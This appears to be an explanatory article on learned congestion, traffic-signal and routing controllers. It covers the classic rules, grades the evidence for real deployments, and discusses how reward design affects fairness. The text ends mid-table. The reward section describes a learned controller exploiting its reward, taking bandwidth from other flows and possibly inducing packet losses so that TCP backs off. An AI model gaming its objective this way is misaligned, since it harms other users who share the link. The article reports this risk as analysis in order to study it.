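# Deploying learned controllers in internet congestion control, road traffic and routing: what has gone wrong and how operators check them

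## How shared networks and roads are controlled

A learned controller is a control rule that comes from training, on recorded data or in simulation, rather than from an engineer writing it by hand. Researchers and operators have tried such controllers in internet congestion control, which sets how fast each computer sends data; in road traffic, where a controller times signals or sets speed limits; and in routing, which picks the paths that data takes across a network. Most of them come from reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error. Networks and roads already run on hand-written rules, some nearly forty years old, and a learned replacement has to beat those rules without hurting the other people on the same link or road.

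### Queues, delay and the congestion window

The slowest link on a network path, called the bottleneck, limits everyone whose data crosses it, much as a junction or the loss of a lane limits everyone on a road. Computers send data in packets, typically of up to 1,500 bytes. When packets reach the bottleneck faster than it can forward them, the router in front of it queues them in memory called a buffer. When the buffer is full, the router drops any new packets that arrive.

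The receiver returns a short acknowledgement for the data it gets. The time from sending a packet to getting its acknowledgement is the round-trip time (RTT). The RTT on an empty path is the base RTT, and any queue adds to it. Multiplying the bottleneck's capacity by the base RTT gives the bandwidth-delay product (BDP), the amount of data that fills the path without forming a queue. A 100 Mbps link with a base RTT of 40 milliseconds has a BDP of 4 million bits, which is 500 kilobytes or about 330 packets.

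A sender controls its rate mainly through its congestion window, the most unacknowledged data it may have in transit at one time. Throughput is roughly the window divided by the RTT. In the example, a window of 500 kilobytes just fills the link, so raising it to 750 kilobytes does not increase the sender's throughput. The extra 250 kilobytes sit in the queue and delay every packet that passes through it by 20 milliseconds, including packets from other senders.

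When a sender's window is larger than the path can hold, the excess packets form a queue that does not drain by itself. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, gives the example of a path that holds 16 packets and a sender with a window of 22. Six packets wait at the bottleneck throughout the transfer, because the sender adds a new packet to the queue each time the router removes one.

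### The collapse of 1986 and the rule that answered it

In October 1986 the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32 kilobits per second to 40 bits per second. The internet then had 10,000 users, according to *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*, a history from the US research network ESnet. It was also badly overloaded. The revised version of *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson and Karels, 1988) describes routers that commonly dropped 10% of the packets reaching them.

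Much of the fault lay in the computers at either end of a connection. TCP, the protocol that delivers data reliably over the internet, starts a timer when it sends data and resends the data if no acknowledgement arrives in time. The timers allowed too little for variation in the round-trip time (RTT), and Jacobson estimated that they could cope with a load of at most 30% of capacity. Above that, senders retransmitted packets that were only delayed in a queue. The duplicates lengthened the queue, which caused more timers to expire. In one trace of a connection starting up without the later fixes, the sender used only 35% of the available bandwidth productively and transmitted some of the data five times.

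Jacobson and Karels repaired the timers and added two rules for the window. One, slow start, opens a new connection's window from a single packet and doubles it every RTT, so that the connection does not begin with a burst. The other governs the connection from then on:

- if a packet is lost, halve the window;
- otherwise, add about one packet to the window per RTT.

This is additive increase, multiplicative decrease (AIMD), which the two adopted from a scheme by the computer scientist Raj Jain and colleagues. The sender treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion, because on most paths far less than 1% of packets were lost to damage in transit. Queues in an overloaded network grow exponentially, so the cut has to be multiplicative. The increase has to be small because, as Jacobson put it, a network is easy to saturate and slow to recover.

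Jacobson tested the rule on four transfers sharing one link of 25 kilobytes per second. Without the rule, 4,000 of 11,000 packets were retransmissions, and duplicates used up 6 kilobytes per second of capacity. One transfer got 8 kilobytes per second while another got 0.5. With the rule, only 89 of 8,281 packets were retransmissions, and the transfers got 8, 8, 4.5 and 4.5 kilobytes per second. The remaining difference arose because two of the receivers ran older software that delayed acknowledgements.

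AIMD also moves unequal senders toward equal shares. Suppose two flows share a path that holds 100 packets, with windows of 90 and 10, and both lose a packet whenever the path is full. Each halves its window, to 45 and 5, which shrinks the gap from 80 to 40. Each then adds one packet per round trip, which keeps the gap at 40, and after 25 round trips they fill the path again at 70 and 30. If both grew by the same percentage instead, the ratio would stay at nine to one.

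A common measure of this is Jain's fairness index, named after the same Raj Jain. For *n* flows with throughputs *x*, it is

J = (Σx)² / (n · Σx²)

Two flows at 90 and 10 Mbps give 100² / (2 × (8,100 + 100)) = 10,000 / 16,400, or about 0.61. Two flows at 50 Mbps give 10,000 / (2 × 5,000) = 1. If the path above carries 100 Mbps, the two flows move like this:

| When the path fills | First flow (Mbps) | Second flow (Mbps) | Jain's index |
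|---|---|---|---|
| First time | 90 | 10 | 0.61 |
| Second time | 70 | 30 | 0.86 |
| Third time | 60 | 40 | 0.96 |
| Fourth time | 55 | 45 | 0.99 |

The index's lowest value is 1/n for n flows, so a score of 0.61 for two flows is close to the floor of 0.5. The index also ignores wasted capacity, so two flows sending at 5 Mbps each on a 100 Mbps link score a perfect 1. Jacobson's four transfers score about 0.75 without AIMD and 0.93 with it, but these scores don't reflect the 6 kilobytes per second that disappeared without AIMD.

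The table also assumes that both flows have the same base RTT. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) point out in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* that AIMD shares bandwidth fairly in that case but has trouble doing so when base RTTs differ. A flow with half the RTT adds its packet twice as often.

### Cubic and BBR

A learned controller's main rivals are two descendants of these rules. The first, Cubic, is the default in Linux, Windows and Apple systems, and like Jacobson's rule it reacts to loss. When a loss occurs, it records the current window size as W_max and cuts the window to 0.7 of that size. The window then grows along the curve W(t) = C(t − K)³ + W_max, where t is the time since the cut, K is the time needed to return to W_max, and C sets how aggressively the window grows. Growth is fast at first, slows near W_max, and speeds up again if no loss occurs there.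 Because growth depends on clock time and not on round trips, a flow with twice the round-trip time of its neighbour gets about half the throughput. Xu, Ha and colleagues, in the 2023 standard *CUBIC for Fast and Long-Distance Networks*, note that under the older rule it could get as little as a quarter. They also record that operating-system makers deployed Cubic worldwide without going through the internet standards body's evaluation process for new congestion controls; it was standardised later, on the basis of a decade of use.

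Google's BBR builds a model of the path. It takes the highest recent delivery rate as the bandwidth and the lowest RTT of the past ten seconds as the base RTT, and multiplies the two to estimate the BDP. It then paces its packets to match these estimates. Every few seconds it briefly cuts its data in flight to about half the estimated BDP, so that any queue it has created can drain and it can measure the RTT again. *BBR Congestion Control* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026), the draft specification of version 3, argues against relying on loss. With small buffers, a short burst can cause a loss on a link that is mostly idle, and a Cubic sender slows down unnecessarily. With large buffers, Cubic fills the whole buffer before it gets any signal, which delays all the traffic passing through it. Over a path with a 100-millisecond RTT, Cubic can sustain 10 Gbps only if it goes more than 40 seconds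 between losses. BBRv3 still responds to loss, backing off when more than 2% of packets are lost in a round trip. Mazilu and colleagues found that two BBRv3 flows divided a deeply buffered link very unevenly.

### Signal timing

A traffic signal divides the use of a junction by time. A phase is a set of movements that the signal lets go together, such as all north–south traffic going straight on. The clearance times between phases consist of a yellow interval and often a red clearance interval, during which the old phase has red and the new one does not yet have green.

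Engineers calculate these from the physics of stopping a car. The usual formula for the yellow is the driver's reaction time plus the approach speed divided by twice the braking rate. With a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 10 feet per second per second, an approach at 30 mph (44 feet per second) needs 3.2 seconds, and a 4% downgrade adds 0.4. For a junction 70 feet wide, the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA)'s *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* adds 2 seconds of red clearance, for a total of 5.6 seconds. Its successor, the National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015), subtracts a second from the red clearance because research found that vehicles do not enter the junction until about a second after their light turns green. If the yellow is too short, the light turns red on drivers who cannot stop in time. A yellow that is too long also does harm, according to FHWA's *Yellow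 Change Intervals*, because drivers start to treat it as more green. The case for red clearance is weaker, since a long-term study for Minnesota found that crashes fell for about a year after its introduction but the benefit then disappeared.

Each green light has a minimum and a maximum length. Typical minimums are 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn and 10 to 15 seconds for through traffic on a fast main road. A green that ends sooner than drivers expect raises the risk of rear-end crashes. Pedestrians often need a longer green, because the walk signal normally lasts at least 7 seconds and crossing 60 feet at 3.5 feet per second takes another 17. The maximum green, 50 to 70 seconds on a fast main road, limits how long people on the other approaches wait, even when a vehicle detector fails. A failed detector normally reports a car all the time, which would otherwise hold the green indefinitely.

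Within those limits, signals use fixed, actuated or adaptive timing to set when a phase ends. Fixed timing ("pre-timed" in the manuals) repeats the same sequence with the same durations, usually with different plans for different hours. It needs no detectors and makes neighbouring signals easy to coordinate, but it cannot respond to an unexpected surge in traffic. Actuated timing uses detectors in the road. The green continues while cars keep arriving and ends when a long enough gap appears or the green reaches its maximum length. A semi-actuated signal has detectors only on the minor movements and otherwise stays green for the main road. The National Academies' *Appendix A. Glossary* defines "adaptive" only as an advanced system that does not operate with time-of-day plans, but in practice it means that software keeps recalculating the timings from measured traffic. Adaptive control does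 not require learning. For example, MaxPressure, a hand-written rule that researchers often use as a baseline, picks the next phase by comparing queue lengths.

### Routing and traffic engineering

Congestion control determines how much data enters a path, and routing determines which path that is. In the simplest routing scheme, each link has a weight, and routers send all traffic for a destination along the path with the lowest total weight. This can overload one link while another is idle. For example, if an operator has 12 Gbps to carry between two cities over two 10 Gbps routes, this scheme puts all 12 on one route and loses at least 2. Putting 6 on each route leaves both at 60% of capacity. Choosing such splits is called traffic engineering. An operator typically measures or forecasts the traffic between every pair of points in its network, solves an optimisation problem, often to minimise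 the load on the busiest link, installs the resulting splits in the routers, and repeats this every few minutes. If the splits respond too strongly to the latest measurements, traffic can swing back and forth between routes.

### One step of reinforcement learning

People designed all the rules so far by reasoning about queues. Reinforcement learning starts with a policy, a function (now usually a neural network) that maps what the controller observes to what it does, and improves it through experience. Song, Eder and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a simulated row of junctions in *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors*, and their set-up is simple enough to follow one decision from start to finish.

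1. **Observation.** The controller receives the density of traffic on each lane leading into the junction. Say the north–south lanes are crowded and the east–west lanes, which have the green, are nearly empty.
2. **Action.** The policy has two choices, to keep the current phase or switch. It gives each a probability, and the controller draws one. Say it switches: 2 seconds of amber follow, then 15 seconds of green for north–south.
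3. **Reward.** The simulator returns a number, here minus the length of the queues. If nine cars are waiting, the reward is −9. The controller then observes the lanes again and makes its next decision, 17 seconds after the last.
4. **Update.** After a batch of such steps, the training algorithm compares the rewards that followed each action with what it had predicted from that situation. It adjusts the network so that actions which turned out better than predicted become more likely and the others less so.

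The update takes into account rewards over many later steps, usually giving distant ones less weight, because a switch that loses time now may save more a minute later. The algorithm in this case, proximal policy optimization, also limits how much one batch can change the policy. Song and colleagues ran 500 simulations of 10,000 seconds each, or nearly 300,000 decisions per junction, all at a single level of demand. The policy learned what a good signal plan looks like only from the reward and the simulator. In this simplified simulator, every car goes straight on, and the 2-second amber is shorter than the 3-second minimum that the manuals recommend for real roads.

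A learned congestion controller goes through the same loop much faster. It typically observes throughput, delay and loss, acts by changing its window or sending rate, and gets a reward that rises with throughput and falls with delay. Mazilu and colleagues give the usual argument for trying this, which is that networks and applications keep changing while a hand-designed rule stays fixed after deployment. A policy that an operator freezes after training has the same limitation.

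### Partial information and effects on others

Senders, traffic signals and routing systems all act on incomplete, outdated information. A sender detects a loss only after much of a round trip, and it gets no indication when it is using less than its fair share. Jacobson's rule therefore has to keep increasing the sending rate until a packet is dropped, on a link that other people are using. He thought that only the routers, where flows meet, had enough information to enforce fair shares. A traffic signal responds only to the cars its detectors register. If the only detector is well back from the stop line, a car can wait between the two undetected. A traffic-engineering system splits traffic for the next few minutes based on measurements from the last few.

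Each controller's decisions also change what the others observe. BBR uses the lowest recent round-trip time (RTT) to estimate the path's delay without a queue. This estimate is good when every flow at the bottleneck runs BBR and they all let the queue drain, but a Cubic flow that keeps the queue full makes it too high. On the road, the cars released by one green signal become the traffic arriving at the next. Song and colleagues put copies of one policy on 13 junctions in a row, with no communication between them. A car got through a single junction without stopping about 93% of the time, so if the junctions had been independent, about 39% of cars would have passed all 13 without a stop. With the junctions 700 metres apart, 57% did. The interaction happened to help there, but the reward did not encourage it. Each policy's training had counted only the queues at its own junction, so a policy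 that emptied its queue into a jam further on would have scored just as well.

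## Which learned controllers are in service and which are only proposed

Song and colleagues' 13 junctions exist only in software. Other learned controllers have run on real network cards and at real traffic lights, one has set speed limits on Interstate 24 in Tennessee, and another spent at least a year in datacentres that carry financial services. The evidence for a controller's use comes in four grades:

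- in simulation, the controller acts on a software model of the network or road;
- on a testbed, it runs on real equipment, but the researchers generate the traffic;
- in a limited trial, it handles real users' traffic at a few sites or for a set period;
- in continuous service, an operator relies on it from day to day.

A controller doesn't get a higher grade for being commercially available, because a manufacturer can ship a feature that few customers turn on. A controller with a low grade may still be in use, since companies can run controllers in their own networks without publishing anything about them.

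### NVIDIA's RL-CC

Servers in a datacentre often use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other's main processor. The network card then has to handle congestion itself. The usual rule is DCQCN, which engineers wrote by hand. Switches mark packets when a queue builds up, and a card cuts its sending rate when it is notified of the marks.

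NVIDIA, which makes network cards as well as AI chips, has tried to replace such rules with a learned policy called RL-CC. Tessler, Shpigelman and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control*, trained it in simulation. Each flow runs its own copy of the policy, which receives only that flow's sending rate, round-trip time and previous action. The action is a number by which the card multiplies the rate, so 1.1 means sending 10% faster. Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*, adjusted the reward and moved the policy onto real cards. Their reward is

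reward = −(target − max(RTT / base RTT − β, 0) × √rate)²

A flow gets the highest possible reward, zero, when its excess delay times the square root of its rate equals the target. Flows with the same relative delay can all get zero only if they send at the same rate. The reward therefore favours equal shares, although no copy of the policy has data about the other flows. The constant β stops the policy from slowing down in response to the small delays that occur when packets collide by chance on a link with spare capacity.

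Fuhrer and colleagues set the target to 0.064 and β to 1.5. With rates measured as fractions of the link's speed, N flows sharing a link equally should settle at an RTT of 1.5 + 0.064√N times its base value. That is about 2 times the base value for 64 flows and 4.4 times for 2,048. Delay in their simulator grew in roughly that proportion, from 12 to 27 microseconds.

The trained policy was a neural network with 2,753 parameters, too large for the processor that runs congestion control on a ConnectX-6Dx card. That processor has a few hundred bytes of spare memory and cannot do floating-point arithmetic. Speed was a bigger obstacle. A round trip in a datacenter takes around 10 microseconds, so the researchers allowed the policy 2 microseconds per decision. A smaller version of the neural network, converted to integer arithmetic, took 450 microseconds, or about 45 round trips, by which time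 the queue that prompted the decision may have overflowed or drained. A simpler neural network that looked at a short window of past measurements instead of keeping a running memory still took 17 microseconds.

They solved this by distillation, which means training a simple model to copy a complicated one. They ran the finished policy in the simulator, recorded what it observed and did, and fitted decision trees to the record. The result is at most ten trees, each applying up to four yes/no tests to recent measurements, with their outputs added together. A card can run this as a series of if-else statements in 0.9 microseconds. Copying a working policy is much easier than training decision trees directly by trial and error, because that kind of learning depends on many small adjustments, which suit a neural network.

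In a test on seven cards, the slow networks delivered 91% of the link's capacity with 16 flows, slightly more than the trees' 86%. With 64 flows, the delay cut the networks' figure to about a third, and they lost about 60,000 packets per flow. The trees still delivered 86% and lost fewer than two packets per flow. In the simulator, which assumed 2 microseconds per decision for both the simpler network and the trees, the two performed almost identically. A simulator that leaves out the controller's computing time would not have shown the problem at 64 flows.

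The main test used 64 servers with 100 Gbps links, and most runs lasted a minute. Fuhrer and colleagues compared RL-CC with DCQCN and with their own version of Swift, a delay-based rule from Google that has no official release for these cards. When every server sent to every other over 64 flows, DCQCN lost 225 packets per flow and the other two lost none. With 2,048 flows, RL-CC lost 1.2 packets per flow, Swift 6.5 and DCQCN 27. When many servers sent to one, DCQCN delivered slightly more data than RL-CC but with much longer delays. RL-CC also did worse than a rival on 32-byte messages, because it cut its rate too quickly for such small transfers.

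The researchers also fed the trees artificial situations to find out what the policy had learned. When an underused link becomes congested, RL-CC cuts its rate by 11%, then by 6% if the congestion persists, whereas DCQCN cuts more deeply the longer congestion marks continue. When an underused link reaches its target delay, RL-CC immediately cuts its rate by 8%. Fuhrer and colleagues interpret this as allowing for the other flows, which are probably speeding up too.

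They describe the cluster as a live datacentre, but the traffic came from benchmark programs, so this is testbed evidence. It is less clear whether customers use RL-CC. Tessler and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2022 conference paper that it "is being productized to replace heuristics in some of the largest datacenters". In *The Data Center's Traffic Cop*, a company blog post from about the same time, Merritt promised that it was coming soon but said that the version fast enough for network hardware was still a work in progress.

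NVIDIA's product documentation does not support this. *Congestion Control Infrastructure* lists two built-in algorithms, DCQCN and ZTR-RTT. According to NVIDIA's *ZTR-RTT CC Algorithm*, ZTR-RTT measures delay and applies additive increase and multiplicative decrease, the same principle as Jacobson's rule of 1988. RL-CC, which multiplies the sending rate both to raise it and to lower it, is neither of these. Customers can load their own algorithms onto the cards, so a large operator could still be running RL-CC privately.

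Recent accounts also suggest that operators use hand-written rules. *Pluggable congestion management* (Kashyap, 2026), a set of slides by an Intel engineer, describes DCQCN as commonly deployed. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training At Scale* (2026) describes a network for AI workloads that combines DCQCN with a limit, set by engineers, on outstanding data. The paper states that the limit "is not an adaptive congestion-control algorithm" and suits training jobs with fairly stable traffic.

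### Huawei's tuning of congestion marks

Huawei's less ambitious approach got further toward deployment. DCQCN relies on explicit congestion notification (ECN), in which each switch marks packets when a queue exceeds a set threshold. Lower thresholds keep queues shorter but slow large transfers. The best threshold depends on the traffic. In tests reported in *ACC* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2021), it was 500 kilobytes when eight servers each sent 32 flows to one receiver, and 50 kilobytes when 15 servers each sent eight. Operators can spend weeks or months tuning the thresholds by hand.

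ACC puts a learned policy in each switch to tune the thresholds for marking packets. The policy receives the queue length, the outgoing data rate, the rate of marked packets and the current thresholds for each of the last three time intervals, and picks new thresholds from a fixed set. Its reward combines link use with a score for short queues, weighted 0.7 and 0.3 in Huawei's storage system. The senders keep running DCQCN unchanged. ACC changes the thresholds about once every ten packet round trips, so that DCQCN has time to settle in between. This slower pace also avoids the time limit that RL-CC faced, and a switch has ordinary processors that can run a small neural network.

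Yan and colleagues, most of whom worked at Huawei, reported that ACC had been running for a year in production datacentres, whose services included financial analysis and cloud storage. The scale was modest, with about 300 machines in one of the datacentres. Storage operations per second rose by about 20% after the switches began running ACC.

The 20% gain is less certain than the deployment. In their abstract, Yan and colleagues call the earlier settings "well-tuned", but in describing the production network they say these were static values that the equipment vendors suggested. They also say that the operators introduced machines and applications gradually, which makes a before-and-after comparison harder to interpret. The gain might have been smaller if an expert had spent a month tuning the thresholds, though ACC is largely meant to make that work unnecessary.

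Learned policies are known to handle unfamiliar traffic poorly, and Yan and colleagues tested this by switching abruptly from one kind of workload to another. Flows took much longer to finish for about a second, or roughly 100,000 round trips, after which the policy adapted and did better than the static settings. This was a hard test because they had skipped the usual offline training. The network also kept priority flow control, an older safeguard in which a switch that is running out of buffer tells its neighbour to stop sending. *PET* (2024), which proposes a competing tuner, criticises ACC for considering too few measurements. For example, ACC leaves out how many senders are converging on one receiver.

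Huawei sells switches with a related feature, AI ECN. Huawei's *What Is AI ECN?* (updated February 2024) describes a more cautious design than the research paper's. If the traffic resembles a pattern from training, a neural network sets the threshold. Otherwise the switch falls back on a hand-written search that adjusts the threshold step by step. The trained models come as files that users can load or delete, according to Huawei's *What is Embedded AI (EAI)?*. The manufacturer H3C offers much the same arrangement. According to H3C's *AIOps Configuration Guide*, its version needs a separate licence file, paid or otherwise, and is off by default for every queue.

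None of this shows how many operators use the learned part. Huawei (2021) announced that ACC powers its CloudFabric 3.0 product and that its datacentre networks are widely deployed, but the second claim includes networks without ACC. EANTC (2023), an outside laboratory, compared Huawei's equipment using "dynamic ECN" with the same equipment in a non-optimised configuration. According to Huawei's *Configuring an Intelligent Lossless Network*, dynamic ECN is a separate function that operators have to switch off before they can turn on AI ECN. The laboratory's results may therefore have nothing to do with learning, and they do not include a comparison with carefully tuned thresholds.

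### Internet senders and video calls

Datacentres are an easier setting in one respect, because a single company owns all the equipment, whereas a learned sender on the open internet shares links with other people's software. Research groups developed Orca, Sage and Astraea for the open internet. Meta built a platform, mvfst-rl, for training congestion controllers in its own networking software. *Open-sourcing mvfst-rl, a research platform for managing network congestion with reinforcement learning* describes Meta's first results as promising and expresses the hope of testing the trained controllers in production later, but this plan is not evidence that a trial took place.

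Video calls need a related kind of control. The app estimates how much bandwidth the path can offer and chooses the picture quality to match, since too high an estimate makes the call freeze and too low a one makes it blurry. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning here too, for example in QARC, a rate controller for live video that Mazilu and colleagues cite. An app maker can replace its estimator in a software update, without waiting for new network cards, so we can't infer from the obstacles to deploying RL-CC whether commercial apps already use learned estimators.

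### VivaCity's traffic signals

The British company VivaCity, which makes camera sensors for roads, developed a learned signal controller with Transport for Greater Manchester and ran it in a limited trial with real road users. The first junction went live in January 2020 on the border of Manchester and Salford, and two neighbouring ones followed in mid-2020, according to ITS International's *Vivacity demos AI junction control*. By 2021 the system was controlling five junctions at once. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local-government programme, puts the total at 15 junctions over four years.

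Several sources agree that Manchester used reinforcement learning. UKTIN (2023), the final report of a related project on 5G networks, refers to VivaCity's real-time signal controller as based on this method, and the slides from UKTIN's *SJ5G End of Project Event* (2023) show the controller connected to control hardware in the roadside cabinet. David Watts, an engineer at the transport authority, told Searles of *CiTTi Magazine* that VivaCity trained the policies in simulation before they went live. He described the approach as a flexible algorithm that keeps all the safety-critical features of the signals.

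VivaCity at first had people watch the system, and later built alerts for faults and poor performance so that it could run unattended for long periods. The company describes this work in *Vivacity’s Smart Junctions Journey for Traffic Signals* (Future Transport News), where it also reports that journeys through a junction became 23% shorter on average. Connecting Cambridgeshire attributes that figure to one junction in Salford in 2021. In *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals* (Highways News), published around the same time, the company reported an improvement of up to 30% over existing systems.

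It is unclear what the 23% is measured against, because VivaCity did not name the rival system alongside the figure or say how recently anyone had adjusted that system. Greater Manchester had over 750 junctions on SCOOT, which coordinates groups of signals, and over 250 on MOVA, which mostly runs single junctions. Both adapt to traffic without learning, and the trial area was one of the larger SCOOT regions. The pandemic also made comparison harder because traffic changed with every lockdown, and Watts said it had perhaps curtailed some of the comparisons.

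A pilot in Cambridge was a stricter test because it compared the learned system with a version of MOVA that engineers had just recalibrated. The Greater Cambridge Partnership, a body of local councils and other institutions, approved the pilot in December 2020. VivaCity's *Cambridgeshire and Peterborough* lists MOVA and SCOOT among the existing technologies in the comparison. Journey times for motor traffic were similar under the learned system and the recalibrated MOVA. VivaCity's chief executive, Mark Nicholson, reported this result, which makes it easier to believe than a figure that favoured the company's product.

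The two results can both be true. Suppose a trip through a junction takes 100 seconds with timings that nobody has revised for years, 78 seconds after an engineer recalibrates them and 77 seconds with a learned controller. The learned controller saves 23% compared with the old timings but only about 1% compared with the recalibrated ones, because recalibration alone saves 22%. Most of Huawei's 20% may also have been achievable through recalibration.

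A learned controller that only matches a recalibrated system could still be worth paying for if it keeps performing well without further attention. Watts hoped it would, because conventional systems often need rechecking over the years and a learned one should be able to detect changes in traffic. However, VivaCity has to build, calibrate and validate a simulation of each site before it can train a policy. It says that automation has cut the time this takes by more than half, but any comparison with MOVA should still include those hours.

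In 2021, VivaCity said it would try to have an independent party assess its performance. The company says an outside evaluation later took place in Cambridge, and VivaCity's project manager presented the findings at a conference for signal engineers. One finding was that the company's sensors were as accurate, by day and by night, as the wire loops buried in the road to detect cars. This is the company's account of someone else's evaluation, so a buyer should ask for the evaluators' own report.

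The Cambridge pilot also provides less evidence about reinforcement learning than the work in Manchester. Connecting Cambridgeshire refers only to "machine learning algorithms" that made short-term decisions, such as when to end a green, with optimisation across a region left for the future. Greater Cambridge Partnership's *Smart Signals Pilot* (2021) states that VivaCity was still developing the product during the pilot. The new system also came with cameras that detected pedestrians and cyclists better than the older equipment did. Some of the benefit to pedestrians and cyclists may therefore have come from the cameras, and a hand-written controller using the same cameras might have achieved it too.

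### Routing

Automatic routing is in production, but it is not necessarily learned. NVIDIA sells a system called MRC that spreads the traffic of AI training jobs over all available paths and steers around overloaded ones in real time. The company advertises the underlying network as "AI-native", which could refer to the workloads it carries rather than to how paths are chosen. NVIDIA does not mention a trained policy in its description of MRC, and a simple rule that avoids the busiest path could do what the company describes.

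MRC is therefore not evidence for or against learned routing being in service. An operator could use a learned system to choose traffic splits inside its own network without its customers noticing. Classifying such a system as in continuous service would require the operator to report how long it controlled real traffic and what it replaced.

| System | Grade of evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's RL-CC | Testbed | 64 servers with benchmark traffic; customer use unconfirmed |
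| Huawei's ACC | Continuous service, as of 2021 | A year in production, including a site with about 300 machines |
| AI ECN from Huawei and H3C | On sale, extent of use unknown | Manufacturers' documentation |
| Meta's mvfst-rl | Research platform | Meta hoped to test its controllers in production |
| Learned bandwidth estimation for video calls | Research; commercial use an open question | Published designs such as QARC |
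| VivaCity in Greater Manchester | Limited trial | Reinforcement learning at live junctions; 23% gain over an unnamed baseline |
| VivaCity in Cambridge | Limited trial | Journey times similar to recalibrated MOVA; learning method not named |
| Learned routing | Open question | NVIDIA's MRC is in production, but NVIDIA does not describe it as learned |

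## Writing a reward that counts other users

The reward for NVIDIA's RL-CC favours equal shares of bandwidth, but many other rewards do not, so a policy can score well while leaving other users almost none. The standard example is Aurora, an early learned congestion controller whose policy is a small neural network.

### Aurora's reward

Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, trained Aurora to maximise

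reward = 10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss

Throughput is in packets per second, latency is in seconds, and loss is the fraction of packets that the receiver never acknowledges. An extra 100 packets per second adds 1,000 points, enough to offset one extra second of latency. Losing 5% of packets subtracts 100 points, the same as a drop in throughput of 10 packets per second. Jay and colleagues chose these weights to balance throughput against latency on their training links, which carried 100 to 500 packets per second.

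Each training link had only one sender, so every packet in the queue was its own and the reward covered all the delay and loss the sender caused. Once the link was full, sending faster brought no more throughput. On a shared link, sending faster can make another flow back off, and the reward counts the bandwidth taken from that flow as a gain.

Suppose two flows each get 250 packets per second on a link that carries 500. One speeds up until it gets 400 and the other gets 100, and the longer queue delays both by 0.1 seconds. The faster flow gains 1,500 points for throughput and loses 100 for delay. The slower flow loses 1,600 points, but the faster flow's reward doesn't include that loss.

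Training on the sum of the two rewards would only partly fix this. The sum falls by 200 points, entirely because of the higher delay. If the delay had stayed the same, a split of 400 and 100 would have scored the same as 250 each, because a packet per second is worth ten points to any flow, however much it already has. To produce equal shares, the designer also has to make extra throughput worth less to a flow that already has a lot, or penalise the difference between flows.

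PCC Vivace, a controller that keeps testing small changes to its rate while in use, does the former. Its objective is

x^0.9 − 900 × x × (rate of change of RTT) − 11.25 × x × loss

where x is the sending rate. Take two flows at 10 and 90 Mbps, with a steady delay and a fixed loss of 6%. An extra Mbps costs either flow about 0.68 in loss penalty, but it earns the small flow 0.71 and the large one only 0.57. The small flow does better by speeding up and the large one by slowing down. In Aurora's reward, by contrast, 6% loss costs 120 points at any sending rate.

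*Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control* (Liao, Tian and colleagues, 2024) reports that Vivace flows are slow to reach equal shares of bandwidth. On a path with a 120-millisecond RTT, three flows had barely done so by the time they ended. Larger steps fixed this but made the rates unstable on a 12-millisecond path. When several Aurora flows shared an 80 Mbps link in the same study, one flow left the others with no bandwidth.

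Jay and colleagues had warned that Aurora might be unfair, and that training it alongside ordinary TCP traffic could make this worse, because the policy might learn to cause occasional packet losses so that TCP would back off. Adding competing traffic to the simulator without changing the reward gives the policy an opportunity to exploit that traffic.

### Three ways to build in sharing

A designer can start from a hand-written rule that already shares bandwidth. Orca keeps Cubic running and adds a learned policy that adjusts its window. Sage learned from recordings of existing controllers, including some meant to show how to share a link with TCP. The designer then doesn't have to define fairness, but the learned part can interfere with the sharing. Cubic relies on cutting its window after a loss to share bandwidth, and Liao and colleagues suspect that Orca's policy suppresses some of those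 cuts. Mazilu and colleagues found Orca less fair than plain Cubic in many of their tests.

Liao and colleagues' own controller, Astraea, has an explicit fairness term. They trained it with two to five flows on the same link, all running copies of one policy and all receiving the same reward:

reward = 0.1 × link use − 0.02 × delay − loss − 0.02 × unfairness − 0.01 × instability

Unfairness is the standard deviation of the flows' recent throughputs divided by their total. It is 0.4 for two flows at 90 and 10 Mbps and zero for two equal flows. Moving from the unequal split to the equal one adds 0.008 to the reward, as much as using another 8% of the link. With everything else the same, two equal flows that leave 5% of the link idle score better than a 90–10 split that uses the whole link.

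Liao and colleagues decided against using Jain's index for training because it hardly changes when shares are nearly equal. A 60–40 split still scores 0.96. The standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap between two flows, so even small differences affect training. They report that varying the weight on unfairness from 0.05 to 0.35 made little difference, although the 0.02 they list for their trained model is below that range.

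During training, Astraea's algorithm also receives the number of flows and the highest and lowest throughput, but in service each flow has only its own measurements. The policy learned to tolerate more delay when a flow's throughput is low. Since all flows at a bottleneck wait in the same queue, the slow ones speed up and the fast ones slow down. This works best when the competing flows all use Astraea and conditions resemble those in training. Mazilu and colleagues found that its fairness declined outside those conditions.

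A third approach is to give the controller an estimate of its share of the link. In Jury, a design described by Mazilu and colleagues, a neural network receives only changes in delay and loss and outputs a range of allowed rate changes. A fixed rule then picks a value from that range based on the flow's estimated share of the bottleneck. Jury's developers report that it stays fair far outside its training conditions, but Mazilu and colleagues could not test this because the code is not public.

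The fixed rule matters because information about shares does not by itself make a flow give up bandwidth. Under Aurora's reward, a flow with 90% of a link still scores higher by taking 95%.

### The Fair-Aurora experiment

Mbrice and Liu (2026), in *Fair-Aurora*, a university course report from May 2026, tried to make Aurora fairer with small changes. They retrained it in three ways:

- **Reward shaping** subtracts a penalty, λ times the throughput above the flow's estimated fair share.
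- **Added state** keeps the original reward but gives the policy two more inputs, the estimated number of competing flows and the flow's estimated share of capacity.
- **Loss sensitivity** raises the weight on loss from 2,000 to as much as 16,000.

Each modified flow then shared a simulated link with one ordinary Aurora flow for 50 episodes of 400 decisions each. The modified flow ran alone on the link for the first 50 decisions.

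| Change to Aurora | Jain's index | Modified flow (Mbps) | Ordinary flow (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|---|
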